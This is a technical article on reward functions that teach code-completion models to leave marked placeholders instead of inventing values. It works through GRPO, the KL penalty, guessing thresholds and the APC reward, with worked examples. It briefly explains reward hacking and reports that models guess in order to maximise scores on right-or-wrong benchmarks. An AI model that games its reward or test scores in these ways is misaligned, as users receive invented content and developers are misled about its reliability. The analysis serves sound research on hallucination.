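# Penalising placeholders and invented content differently when training language models

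## Gaps, errors and how a reward trains a model

A language model writes by computing probabilities for the next piece of text and choosing from them. When the correct continuation depends on a fact that is missing from its input, the model usually produces a plausible guess. Training can instead teach it to leave a marked gap for a person to fill, if the training treats gaps and wrong guesses differently. In reinforcement learning, now a standard stage in building language models, that difference lies in the reward, a number that a scoring rule assigns to each output.

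Code completion, where a model proposes the next stretch of a program while a developer types, gives a compact example. In a shop's pricing function, one branch sets the price multiplier for ordinary customers to 1.0 and another branch sets it for VIP customers. The VIP figure is a business decision, and nothing in the file records it. Suppose the shop takes ten per cent off, so that the right multiplier is 0.9. A model completing the line might produce any of these:

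```
discount = 0.9      # the right value
discount = 0.8      # a wrong value
discount = [    ]   # a placeholder
```

*From Guessing to Placeholding* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes a reward function for training a model to choose between guessing and leaving a placeholder. A placeholder is a marked gap that the model leaves where it is unsure, for a person to fill. In the Tencent system, it is a single special symbol in the model's vocabulary, and the developer can jump to it in the code editor with the Tab key.

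The value 0.8 is invented content, meaning concrete output that is wrong or unsupported. Most researchers call this hallucination. An omission is correct content missing from the output, whether or not anything marks the gap. The placeholder line and the line with 0.8 therefore both contain an omission, because the correct value, 0.9, is missing from each. Zhu and colleagues compare each output with the reference answer and count text that appears only in the output as hallucination and text that appears only in the reference as omission. By this method, the line with 0.8 has both faults and the placeholder line has only an omission.

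A span is a continuous stretch of output, such as a value, a word or a claim. Abstention means declining to commit to an answer, either for one span, by writing a placeholder, or for a whole question, for example by replying "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions or spans for which the model gives concrete content. A completion with ten spans, two of them placeholders, has 80 per cent coverage. A model that guesses everywhere has full coverage however often it is wrong, so coverage means little without an error rate.

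### Why marking the gap matters

Sometimes a model lacks the right value because it is too weak. For example, broader training data would have taught it the correct call to a software library. Zhu and colleagues call this epistemic uncertainty. The shop's discount is an example of what they call aleatoric uncertainty, because the context fits several answers and even a more capable model couldn't tell which one the shop uses. Better models should therefore need fewer placeholders, but they should still need them for values like the discount, unless the figure is in another file they can read.

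Often only a small part of a text is uncertain, and the text around it is easy to predict. In *Learning to Complete Code with Sketches*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2021) give the example of a developer who has just stored a program's first command-line argument in a variable and starts a new line. The developer will probably store the second argument next, but the new variable's name is hard to predict. The paper's model leaves a hole for the name and completes the rest of the line, which is more useful than suggesting nothing or making up a name.

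The placeholder shows the developer that something is missing. A completion that drops the VIP branch and returns the base price omits the same 0.9, but it runs without error and charges VIP customers in full, and the developer may find out from a customer. Unmarked omissions are a particular danger in prose, because the text stays grammatical without the missing sentence. Training can also encourage them. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a paper on long factual answers, explains that if a reward deducts for unsupported content but ignores missing content, a model can improve its score by keeping only the claims it is confident about.

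Zhu and colleagues argue for placeholders because they take less work to fix than wrong values. A developer must notice a wrong value, move to it, delete it and type the right one, whereas a placeholder requires only the typing. A placeholder is still a nuisance where the context plainly calls for 1.0, and the researchers concede that the benefit may diminish when code goes into an automatic pipeline with no developer to fill in the value.

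### Training on examples and training on scores

Supervised fine-tuning uses a collection of prompts paired with answers. For each pair, the training procedure computes the probability the model gives to each token of the answer (a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol). It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the answer. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of these methods, that this procedure gives every token of the example the same weight.

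What the model learns about gaps therefore depends on the examples. If every example ends in a concrete value, the model learns to write concrete values, even where it has no basis for them. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers. If some examples contain placeholders, the model learns to write placeholders in similar places. But an example of the right output doesn't show how bad other outputs would have been. For instance, "discount = 0.9" doesn't show whether 0.8 is a worse mistake than a gap.

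*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a loop. The model receives a prompt and produces sample responses, and a reward function gives each response a number. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more probable, and the loop starts again with the updated model. The reward function can be any computation that produces a number, such as a count of mismatched characters, so the designer can penalise different faults by different amounts.

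The training loop can only score what the model samples, so if a model never writes a placeholder, even a large reward for placeholders changes nothing. However, Clay and colleagues note that a reward that gives partial credit for coming close can lead a model step by step towards outputs it almost never produced at first. Code models almost never write placeholders unprompted, and the usual remedy is simpler. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on examples with placeholders before applying a reward. Guo and colleagues had done something similar in 2021. They had no data with holes in it, so they cut random pieces out of ordinary code and trained on the result before starting reinforcement learning.

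### Scoring each output against its group

A raw reward of 0.4 is hard to interpret. It may be excellent on a difficult prompt and poor on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that Zhu and colleagues use, deals with this by sampling several outputs for the same prompt and comparing them with each other. If a group of G outputs receives rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

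$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. A positive advantage means that the output did better than its group and training makes it more probable. A negative one makes it less probable, and the size of the number sets how strongly. Dividing by the standard deviation is called group normalisation.

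Suppose a model produces four outputs for the discount line: 0.9 (the correct value), 0.8, 0.75 and a placeholder. The simplest reward gives 1 for the correct value and 0 for everything else, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The correct output's reward is 0.75 above the mean, and each of the others is 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is √((0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4) = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. An output's advantage is its reward's distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation, so the correct output gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and the other three each get −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

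These figures follow the convention in *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026), which divides the summed squares by the number of outputs. *SPPO* (2026) divides by one less than that number, which would give 1.5 and −0.5. Both conventions rank the outputs in the same order.

In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an output receives that output's advantage. The opening "discount =" appears in all four outputs, and since the four advantages add up to zero, the updates to it roughly cancel. Training therefore mainly changes the parts where the outputs differ. This works less well in a long output, where one wrong value among forty good lines lowers the advantage of every token, and the error can be isolated only by comparison with many other samples.

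### What a right-or-wrong reward does to a placeholder

In the group above, the placeholder's advantage is −0.58, the same as that of the wrong answers 0.8 and 0.75. Training therefore discourages all three equally, although the developer would much rather have the placeholder than either wrong number. The reward function gives the same value to every answer that is not correct, so the difference is lost before GRPO compares the answers.

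Over many groups, the placeholder does worse than guessing. Its reward is always 0, the lowest possible, so it can never rise above the group mean and its advantage can never be positive. A guess is sometimes right, and if the model has a one in ten chance of guessing the shop's figure correctly, guessing gets an average reward of 0.1.

Without the lucky output, the group holds three wrong values and a placeholder. All four rewards are 0, so their standard deviation is also 0 and the formula is undefined. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that implementations typically skip such a prompt. Wei and colleagues show that in a group of just two responses, an abstention and a hallucination, neither has an advantage over the other under a right-or-wrong reward. The model therefore learns nothing from prompts on which it never finds the right value, even though these are the prompts where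 a placeholder is most clearly warranted.

The repair is to give the placeholder a reward of its own, somewhere between right and wrong. Half a point will do for illustration:

| Output | Reward, right or wrong only | Advantage | Reward, half a point for a placeholder | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.51 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.90 |
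| placeholder | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The placeholder now gains probability, and the wrong values lose more than before. The placeholder's advantage still depends on the other outputs in its group. In a group of three correct outputs and one placeholder, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, and the placeholder's advantage is −1.73. A reward of 0.5 therefore encourages placeholders where the model mostly fails and discourages them where it mostly succeeds, as a designer would want.

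Group normalisation means that only the relative spacing of the rewards matters. Wei and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For the four outputs in the table, this yields the same advantages as 1, 0.5 and 0, because it is the same scale stretched and shifted. The placeholder's position between the highest and lowest rewards matters because it sets the guessing threshold, the probability of being right above which a guess has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

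### The KL penalty

If placeholders earn any credit, a model might learn to write them nearly everywhere, or to produce some other odd pattern of text that happens to score well. Researchers call this reward hacking, when the score rises but the quality it was supposed to measure does not. The common safeguard is the KL penalty, a training term that discourages the model from moving far from its starting version. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two models assign probability to possible outputs. It is the average, over text sampled from the current model, of the logarithm of the ratio between the text's probability under the current model and its probability under the starting one. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge.

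Suppose the starting model puts a placeholder after "discount =" 20 per cent of the time, and training raises this to 80 per cent without changing the relative frequencies of the concrete values. The divergence at that position is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8), or about 0.83. *DeepSeekMath* multiplied the divergence by 0.04 before subtracting it from the training objective, so the deduction here would be about 0.03. If the model wrote a placeholder there every time, the deduction would be about 0.06.

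The starting version is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, so the penalty resists both increases and decreases in its use of placeholders. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this kind of penalty as the most popular way, as of 2026, to keep a model close to its starting version, though *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that some recent models have been trained without it. The deduction of 0.06 in the example is small next to advantages that range from −0.90 to 1.51. If needless placeholders earn a higher reward, a KL penalty of this strength will probably slow their spread rather than stop it.

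## How the penalties decide when guessing pays

Suppose a model's best guess for a missing value has probability p of being right. The reward is r_c for a correct value, r_a for abstaining and r_w for a wrong value. A guess earns r_c with probability p and r_w with probability 1 − p, while abstaining earns r_a for certain. Guessing therefore has the higher expected reward when

$$p\,r_c + (1-p)\,r_w > r_a, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}$$

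The fraction on the right is the guessing threshold. It measures where the reward for abstaining lies on the scale from the reward for a wrong answer to the reward for a correct one. The threshold is 0.5 if a placeholder earns half a point, and also under the rewards of 1, 0 and −1 used by Wei and colleagues. If abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer, the threshold is 0 and any guess with some chance of success is worth making.

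Multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number does not change the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026) use this in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* to shrink large penalties without changing when guessing is worthwhile.

A three-valued reward usually gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. Guessing then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above L/(1 + L). A designer can set this threshold to t by choosing L = t/(1 − t).

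| Penalty L for a wrong answer | Guessing threshold | Expected reward of a guess that is 60% likely to be right | Expected reward of a guess that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 requires raising the penalty L from 9 to 99. The penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, which makes training harder to keep stable.

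The rule comes from pattern recognition, where a machine assigns an input, such as a scanned character, to one of several classes. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces it to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. In Chow's model, misclassifying and declining to classify each carry a loss, and the machine should decline when classifying has the higher expected loss. If an error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, the machine should classify only when the most likely class has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, for which the threshold is 0.8. That threshold corresponds to a penalty of 4 on the table's scale.

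*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which they never are in practice. Suppose L is 3 and a model gives a guess an 80 per cent chance of being right when the true figure is 60 per cent. The guess has an estimated value of 0.2, but it will earn −0.6 on average. Training may also fail to produce a model that follows the rule. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that under certain conditions training can push a model towards abstaining on everything.

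### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep inventing content partly because most tests have a guessing threshold of zero. They prove that on a test with right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. For example, if a model has no information about a stranger's birthday, naming any date scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. A placeholder loses to guessing under a right-or-wrong reward for the same reason.

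The researchers looked at ten widely used benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than an answer with factual errors.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns below convert its results to points per 100 questions under the scoring rule.

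| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score with L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks above the other model, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of only 0.09 per wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8 per cent, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2, but its error rate rose from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent. About one in eleven of the extra guesses was right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

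The proof shows which behaviour maximises a test score, but it is harder to establish whether test scores are a large part of why deployed models guess. Kalai and colleagues argue, plausibly, that developers choose data, training methods and finished models by their benchmark results, but they do not measure how much invented content this causes.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Their remedy is to tell the model the scoring rule. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, and an explanation that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3, which is the value in the 2026 version.) India's JEE engineering entrance exam also penalises wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and candidates know the rule before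 they start.

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model may score well on one test and a model that guesses more freely on another, though neither behaviour is a mistake. Stating the penalty in the question lets the same model adjust how readily it guesses, and a test with several penalties can check whether it does.

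In February 2026 the researchers tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce invented answers, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy scoring (Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1, the method raised every model's score (Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55).

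The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so always replying "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 per cent of the answers a model chose to give were right, although its instructions were to answer only when its confidence was above that level. Stating the penalty therefore can't replace training. He and colleagues later trained a single model to abstain more as the stated threshold rose, which other researchers had tried and failed to do.

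### The rule at a single position

Kalai and colleagues treat an answer as wrong if it contains any falsehood. This works for a question about someone's birthday, but it is too coarse for a code completion, where one doubtful value may sit among many easily predicted tokens. Zhu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to each token separately, and measure outcomes by the burden on the developer instead of by points.

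In their model a correct token costs nothing. A placeholder costs C_PC, the effort of filling it in, and a wrong token costs C_HC, the effort of finding and correcting it. (PC stands for placeholder completion and HC for hard completion, the researchers' name for output without placeholders.) They assume that a guessing model always picks its most probable candidate, whose probability they call P_max, and that this probability is accurate. A guess then has an expected cost of C_HC × (1 − P_max), and the placeholder is cheaper when

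$$P_{\max} < 1 - \frac{C_{PC}}{C_{HC}}$$

This is Chow's rule again, with the ratio of the two penalties as the penalty for a rejection. Zhu and colleagues estimate from user logs that the ratio is between 0.62 and 0.68. At a ratio of 0.65, the threshold for guessing is 0.35. If the model's best candidate for the shop's VIP multiplier has a probability of 0.3, the average penalty, in units of C_HC, is 0.70 for a guess and 0.65 for a placeholder. If the best candidate has a probability of 0.4, the average penalty for a guess falls to 0.60, so guessing is better.

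A threshold of 0.35 is low enough that a guess can be worth making even when it is more likely to be wrong than right, because a placeholder saves the developer only part of the work. On the exam scale, where a correct answer scores 1 and abstaining scores 0, this threshold corresponds to a penalty of about 0.54 for a wrong answer, roughly half the lowest non-zero penalty in the table above.

The penalty for a completion is the sum of the penalties for its tokens. Zhu and colleagues state that placeholders reduce this total if and only if at least one of them stands where the probability is below the threshold. That condition is too weak, because a badly placed placeholder can raise the total by more than a well-placed one lowers it. At a penalty ratio of 0.65, a placeholder where P_max is 0.2 lowers the expected total by 0.15, and one where P_max is 0.95 raises it by 0.60, so a completion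 with both is worse than one with neither. Placeholders are certain to lower the expected total only if the probability is below the threshold everywhere they are used.

Counting token by token can also miss an uncertain value that is several tokens long. Suppose a value has three tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, assuming the earlier ones are right. Each token is well above 0.35, so under the rule the model should guess all three. But the chance that the whole value is right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343. If the developer fills in or fixes the whole value in one go, with the same ratio of effort between the two, a single placeholder takes slightly less work on average.

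### From probability to entropy

Zhu and colleagues go on to restate the rule in terms of entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability over the candidates. If the candidates have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

It is 0 when one candidate is certain, and ln K when K candidates are equally likely.

Their derivation assumes K equally likely candidates. The top probability is then 1/K, and since H = ln K, this is the same as e^(−H). Putting e^(−H) in place of P_max, the placeholder is cheaper when e^(−H) < 1 − C_PC/C_HC. Taking logarithms gives a critical entropy:

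$$H^* = \ln\left(\frac{C_{HC}}{C_{HC} - C_{PC}}\right)$$

For a cost ratio of 0.65, H* is ln(1/0.35), or about 1.05. Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 0.69, so the model should guess. Three have an entropy of 1.10, so it should leave a placeholder.

The theorem itself has no such restriction. It states that a placeholder has a strictly lower expected cost at any position whose entropy exceeds H*, and this is false when the candidates are not equally likely. Consider a position where one candidate has a probability of 0.5 and the other half is spread evenly over 100 tokens, at 0.005 each. Its entropy is 0.5 × ln 2 + 0.5 × ln 200, or about 3.0, nearly three times H*. Guessing is still cheaper:

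| | Three equally likely candidates | One at 0.5 and 100 at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.10 | 3.00 |
| Top probability | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Expected cost of guessing | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Cost of a placeholder | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Cheaper choice | placeholder | guess |

Ranking the two cases by entropy gives the wrong order, because the model should guess at the position with higher entropy. The long tail of improbable tokens there adds much entropy without making the best candidate less likely to be right.

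One direction of the theorem holds for every distribution. No candidate is more probable than the top one, so −ln pᵢ is at least −ln P_max for each candidate. Entropy is the probability-weighted average of these values, so it is also at least −ln P_max, which means P_max is at least e^(−H). If the entropy is below H*, the top probability must be above the threshold, and guessing has the lower expected penalty. A placeholder can therefore be the better choice only when the entropy is at least H*, though entropy that high doesn't guarantee it.

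Above a certain entropy, a placeholder always has the lower expected penalty, but that entropy is far above H*. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a threshold of 0.35, the entropy can reach about 8.4, equivalent to an even choice among some 4,400 tokens, before the top probability has to fall below 0.35. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, worked out relations of this kind between entropy and the probability of error, including the effect of rejections, in the same year as Chow's paper.

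The counterexample depends on the model choosing its top candidate. If the model sampled in proportion to the probabilities, it would be right only about a quarter of the time at that position, and a placeholder would incur a lower penalty on average. But the theorem assumes that the model chooses its top candidate, and Zhu and colleagues evaluate their models with settings that nearly always select it.

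They acknowledge that the formula assumes equally likely candidates and that real distributions are "highly non-uniform and long-tailed", and they describe the result as a worst-case bound. It is the worst case for guessing, because equally likely candidates give the lowest top probability possible for a given entropy. A result that holds in that case may not hold when the top probability is higher. They say they use entropy because measuring P_max requires access to the model's internal distribution, but calculating entropy requires the same access, and P_max is easier to read off.

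The error has little effect on the rest of their work, because the rule in terms of P_max doesn't depend on the theorem and their training method never calculates H*. They treat the derivation as motivation and let the model learn where placeholders belong from examples and rewards, partly because they tried fixed cut-offs on entropy and on top probability and found no net benefit from either.

### When a gap costs more than an error

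The threshold is reliable only if the two costs used to calculate it are. Zhu and colleagues assume that C_PC, the cost of filling a gap, is always smaller than C_HC, the cost of fixing an error. If the two were equal, the threshold would be 0 and a placeholder would never be worth leaving.

A near miss can take less work to fix than a placeholder. Suppose the developer wants to call `get_customer_discount` and the model writes `get_customer_discounts`. Deleting the last letter takes one keystroke, whereas filling in a placeholder takes 21. The researchers reply that their framework is meant for positions with high entropy, where they expect errors to be inventions or faulty logic, and where reading and rejecting a misleading suggestion also takes effort. This is reasonable for many positions, but entropy doesn't measure how different the candidates are from one another. A hundred variants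 of one function name can have the same entropy as a hundred unrelated functions, and a wrong guess among the variants may still save typing. Judging by the logs, placeholders seem to take less effort on average, but there could still be many positions where they don't.

The shop's discount shows the opposite difficulty. Correcting 0.8 to 0.9 means changing only one digit. Almost all the work is in noticing the error, and a developer who doesn't notice it will overcharge or undercharge customers until somebody complains. Suppose that fixing a wrong value counts as 1 unit of harm, filling a placeholder as 0.65 and missing a wrong value as 50, and that developers miss one wrong value in 50. The average harm from a wrong value is then 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50, or 1.98, and the guessing threshold rises from 0.35 to 0.67. These figures are invented, but they show how strongly the threshold depends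 on rare missed errors, which a count of keystrokes leaves out.

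## A reward function for placeholders in code

The rule from the previous section depends on how much work each completion leaves for the developer. There is no developer to ask during training, so Zhu and colleagues estimate the work by comparing each output with a stored target, character by character. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), designers often do this for code completion because a completion is often a fragment that cannot run on its own. Running it would therefore take too many resources or provide too little information to be the main source of reward.

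The reward function in the Adaptive Placeholder Completion (APC) method starts with a similarity score between 0 and 1 and subtracts a penalty for wrong or missing characters.

### Comparing the output with the target

The similarity score is edit similarity:

$$\text{ES}(\hat{y}, y^*) = \frac{2 \times \text{LCS}(\hat{y}, y^*)}{|\hat{y}| + |y^*|}$$

Here ŷ is the output, y* is the target, and the bars stand for length in characters. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, not necessarily side by side. The score ranges from 0 for texts with no characters in common to 1 for identical texts. A placeholder counts as one character.

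Zhu and colleagues describe this as a ratio based on Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one text into another. Levenshtein distance normally counts replacing one character with another as one edit. The formula above allows only insertions and deletions, like the ratio function in RapidFuzz's Levenshtein module, so a replacement counts as two edits.

The next step sorts the differences into two kinds, using a text-matching tool from Python's *difflib* library. The tool finds the longest unbroken run of characters that the two texts share, then repeats the search in the text on either side of it. (Zhu and colleagues call this the Smith–Waterman algorithm, but the Python documentation describes a different algorithm, related to one by Ratcliff and Obershelp.) C_model is the number of invented characters, which appear only in the output, and C_gt (gt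 for "ground truth") is the number of missing characters, which appear only in the target. Neither count includes the placeholder symbol.

A penalty function then converts the counts into a number between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + 0.1x}$$

An error of four characters gives a penalty of 0.29, one of ten gives 0.50 and one of eighteen gives 0.64. The penalty rises more slowly as the error gets longer, so a long error does not produce an extremely negative reward.

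### Four cases and one formula

The reward depends on whether the output contains a placeholder and whether it contains invented characters:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Identical to the target | 1 |
| Placeholder, nothing invented | ES − α_lazy × f(C_gt) |
| Placeholder and invented characters | ES − f(α_error × C_model + α_lazy × C_gt) |
| No placeholder, not identical to the target | ES − f(C_model + C_gt) |

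The last three cannot fall below −1. The weights α_lazy and α_error determine how heavily missing and invented characters count, respectively, and Zhu and colleagues set both to 1.0.

With those weights, the last two rows have the same formula. The other two fit it as well. An output with a placeholder and nothing invented has a C_model of 0, and an exact match has a similarity of 1 and no penalty. The whole reward therefore reduces to

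$$R = \max\bigl(-1,\ \text{ES} - f(C_{\text{model}} + C_{\text{gt}})\bigr)$$

Zhu and colleagues call a mixture of placeholders and invented content "the worst-case scenario", but this formula has no separate penalty for it. An invented character also adds no more to the penalty than a missing one. A placeholder is penalised less than a wrong guess only because it adds fewer characters to the count. It leaves the target's characters missing, whereas a wrong guess usually leaves them missing and adds invented ones.

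Because the comparison uses only text, correct code can still lose points. If the target is `price * rate` and the model writes `rate * price`, both give the same number. The longest shared run is `price`, and once the tool has matched that, no text remains on the same side of it in both versions. The tool therefore counts seven invented and seven missing characters. The similarity and the penalty are both 0.58, so the reward is 0.

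The counts could also be too high for very long completions. Unless the researchers turned the default setting off, the tool ignores any character that makes up more than 1 per cent of the second text when that text has at least 200 characters. In code, this covers most of the common characters. It probably seldom mattered, because their completions average about a line and a half.

### The discount line, scored

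Now suppose the shop charges VIP customers three quarters of the base price, so the target is `discount = 0.75`. The first 11 of its 15 characters, counting spaces, are easy to predict.

The placeholder version has 12 characters and shares 11 with the target, so its similarity is 22/27, or 0.81. It has invented nothing and lacks the four characters of `0.75`, for a penalty of 0.29. Its reward is 0.53. Other outputs score as follows:

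| Output | Similarity | Invented | Missing | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `discount = 0.75` | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| `discount = [    ]` | 0.81 | 0 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| `discount = 0.9` | 0.90 | 1 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| `discount = get_rate(user)` | 0.55 | 14 | 4 | 0.64 | −0.09 |

The call to `get_rate(user)` is missing the same four characters as the placeholder and adds fourteen others. It scores 0.62 below the placeholder, with 0.26 of the difference coming from similarity and 0.36 from the penalty. The reward works as its designers intended against long wrong guesses like this one.

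The placeholder does not earn more than a near miss. The wrong value `0.9` shares its first two characters with the correct value, `0.75`, so two characters are missing and one is invented. That total of three is lower than the placeholder's four, so the wrong value earns more. The value `0.8`, which Zhu and colleagues give as an example of an arbitrary guess on this line, would also earn 0.67.

For this target, a wrong value scores higher than the placeholder whenever at least as many of its characters match `0.75` as don't. The value `1` has no matching characters and scores 0.48, slightly less than the placeholder. The value `0.5` scores 0.87, although it would undercharge VIP customers by a third. All its characters occur in `0.75` in the same order, so the alignment counts this wrong value purely as an omission of the `7`, with nothing invented.

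Near misses do have some value, though perhaps not enough to justify scoring them so highly. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) asked professional programmers to rate functions written by AI models, with a correct solution for comparison. Of the functions that failed their tests, the programmers rated 42 per cent as at least somewhat useful. How useful they found a function depended almost entirely on how much effort they thought it would take to fix.

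But edit similarity is only a rough guide to that effort. Its correlation with the programmers' ratings was 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Whether the function passed its tests correlated more strongly with the ratings, at 0.62. Dibia and colleagues used whole functions and a slightly different formula for edit similarity, so the figures may not apply exactly to one-line completions. Zhu and colleagues also accept that the score may not reflect how serious an error is.

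Developers also don't always make the small correction that a character count measures. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, tracked what 1,141 developers did with completions after accepting them. In 21 per cent of cases, the first edit removed the completion. When the first edit changed details such as values or names, the next edit removed the completion 23 per cent of the time. A wrong value may therefore lead a developer to throw away the good code around it, which would make the near miss worse than its three characters suggest.

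### Unmarked gaps

The model could also write `discount = ` and leave out the value without marking the gap. This output is missing the same four characters as the placeholder version and gets the same penalty. But it is one character shorter, which raises its similarity to 0.85 and its reward to 0.56, slightly above the placeholder's 0.53.

The same thing happens with any target that contains no placeholder. Deleting the symbol from an output leaves both counts unchanged and shortens the text, so the wrong output gets a slightly higher reward. In this line the developer would soon notice the gap, because the code would not run. But in a web route, `methods=['']` looks much more like finished code than `methods=['[    ]']`.

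Guo and colleagues avoided both problems in their 2021 reward for code with holes, which also compares outputs with complete code. Half of their reward treats each hole as a wildcard for any non-empty text and checks whether the output matches the target. If it matches, this half is the number of tokens the model wrote, excluding holes, divided by the number of tokens in the target; otherwise it is 0. The other half, a measure called ROUGE, ignores holes and gives partial credit for overlapping text.

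On the discount line, the placeholder version fits the target and writes out two of the target's three tokens, counting `0.75` as one token, so its strict half is 0.67. The strict half is 0 for `0.9`, `0.5`, `get_rate(user)` and the unmarked gap. Any wrong token makes the strict half 0, even if its spelling is close to the target's. If ROUGE counts single tokens, the average of the two halves is 0.73 for the placeholder, 0.40 for the unmarked gap and 0.33 for `0.9`.

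Such strictness makes a model more cautious. When Guo and colleagues trained on the strict half of the reward alone, the average C# completion shrank from 7.5 tokens to 5.8. They suggest that the model became more cautious because so few of its outputs earned any reward. ROUGE gives some reward to outputs that are partly right.

### The guessing threshold under the APC reward

Suppose the target is `discount = 0.75`, and that whenever the model writes a concrete value it writes either `0.75` or `get_rate(user)`. A right guess then earns 1, a wrong one −0.09 and the placeholder 0.53, so the guessing threshold is

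$$\frac{0.53 + 0.09}{1 + 0.09} \approx 0.57$$

This is well above the threshold of about 0.35 implied by the researchers' usage logs, so against a long wrong guess the reward favours placeholders more than the logs justify. If the wrong value is `0.9` instead, there is no threshold, because guessing earns more than the placeholder even when the guess is certain to be wrong.

The figure of 0.57 applies to a single prompt with a fixed target. The placeholder's reward depends on that target, which the model isn't given. If the developer wanted `get_rate(user)`, the placeholder would leave 14 characters missing instead of four, and its reward would be only 0.01.

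Suppose that over many similar prompts the developer wants `get_rate(user)` in some and `0.75` in the rest. Guessing `get_rate(user)` beats the placeholder on average if it is right more than 39 per cent of the time, and guessing `0.75` does if it is right more than 18 per cent of the time. With only these two possibilities, at least one guess is always right often enough to beat the placeholder. The placeholder can be the best choice when there are more candidates and none is very likely.

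In the cost model, filling a placeholder takes the same effort whatever belongs there, whereas the reward penalises leaving out a long value more than a short one. That is reasonable to the extent that the developer has more to type, but it also lowers the threshold for guessing long expressions, which take more work to remove when the guess is wrong.

### Is the target the final code or a version with placeholders?

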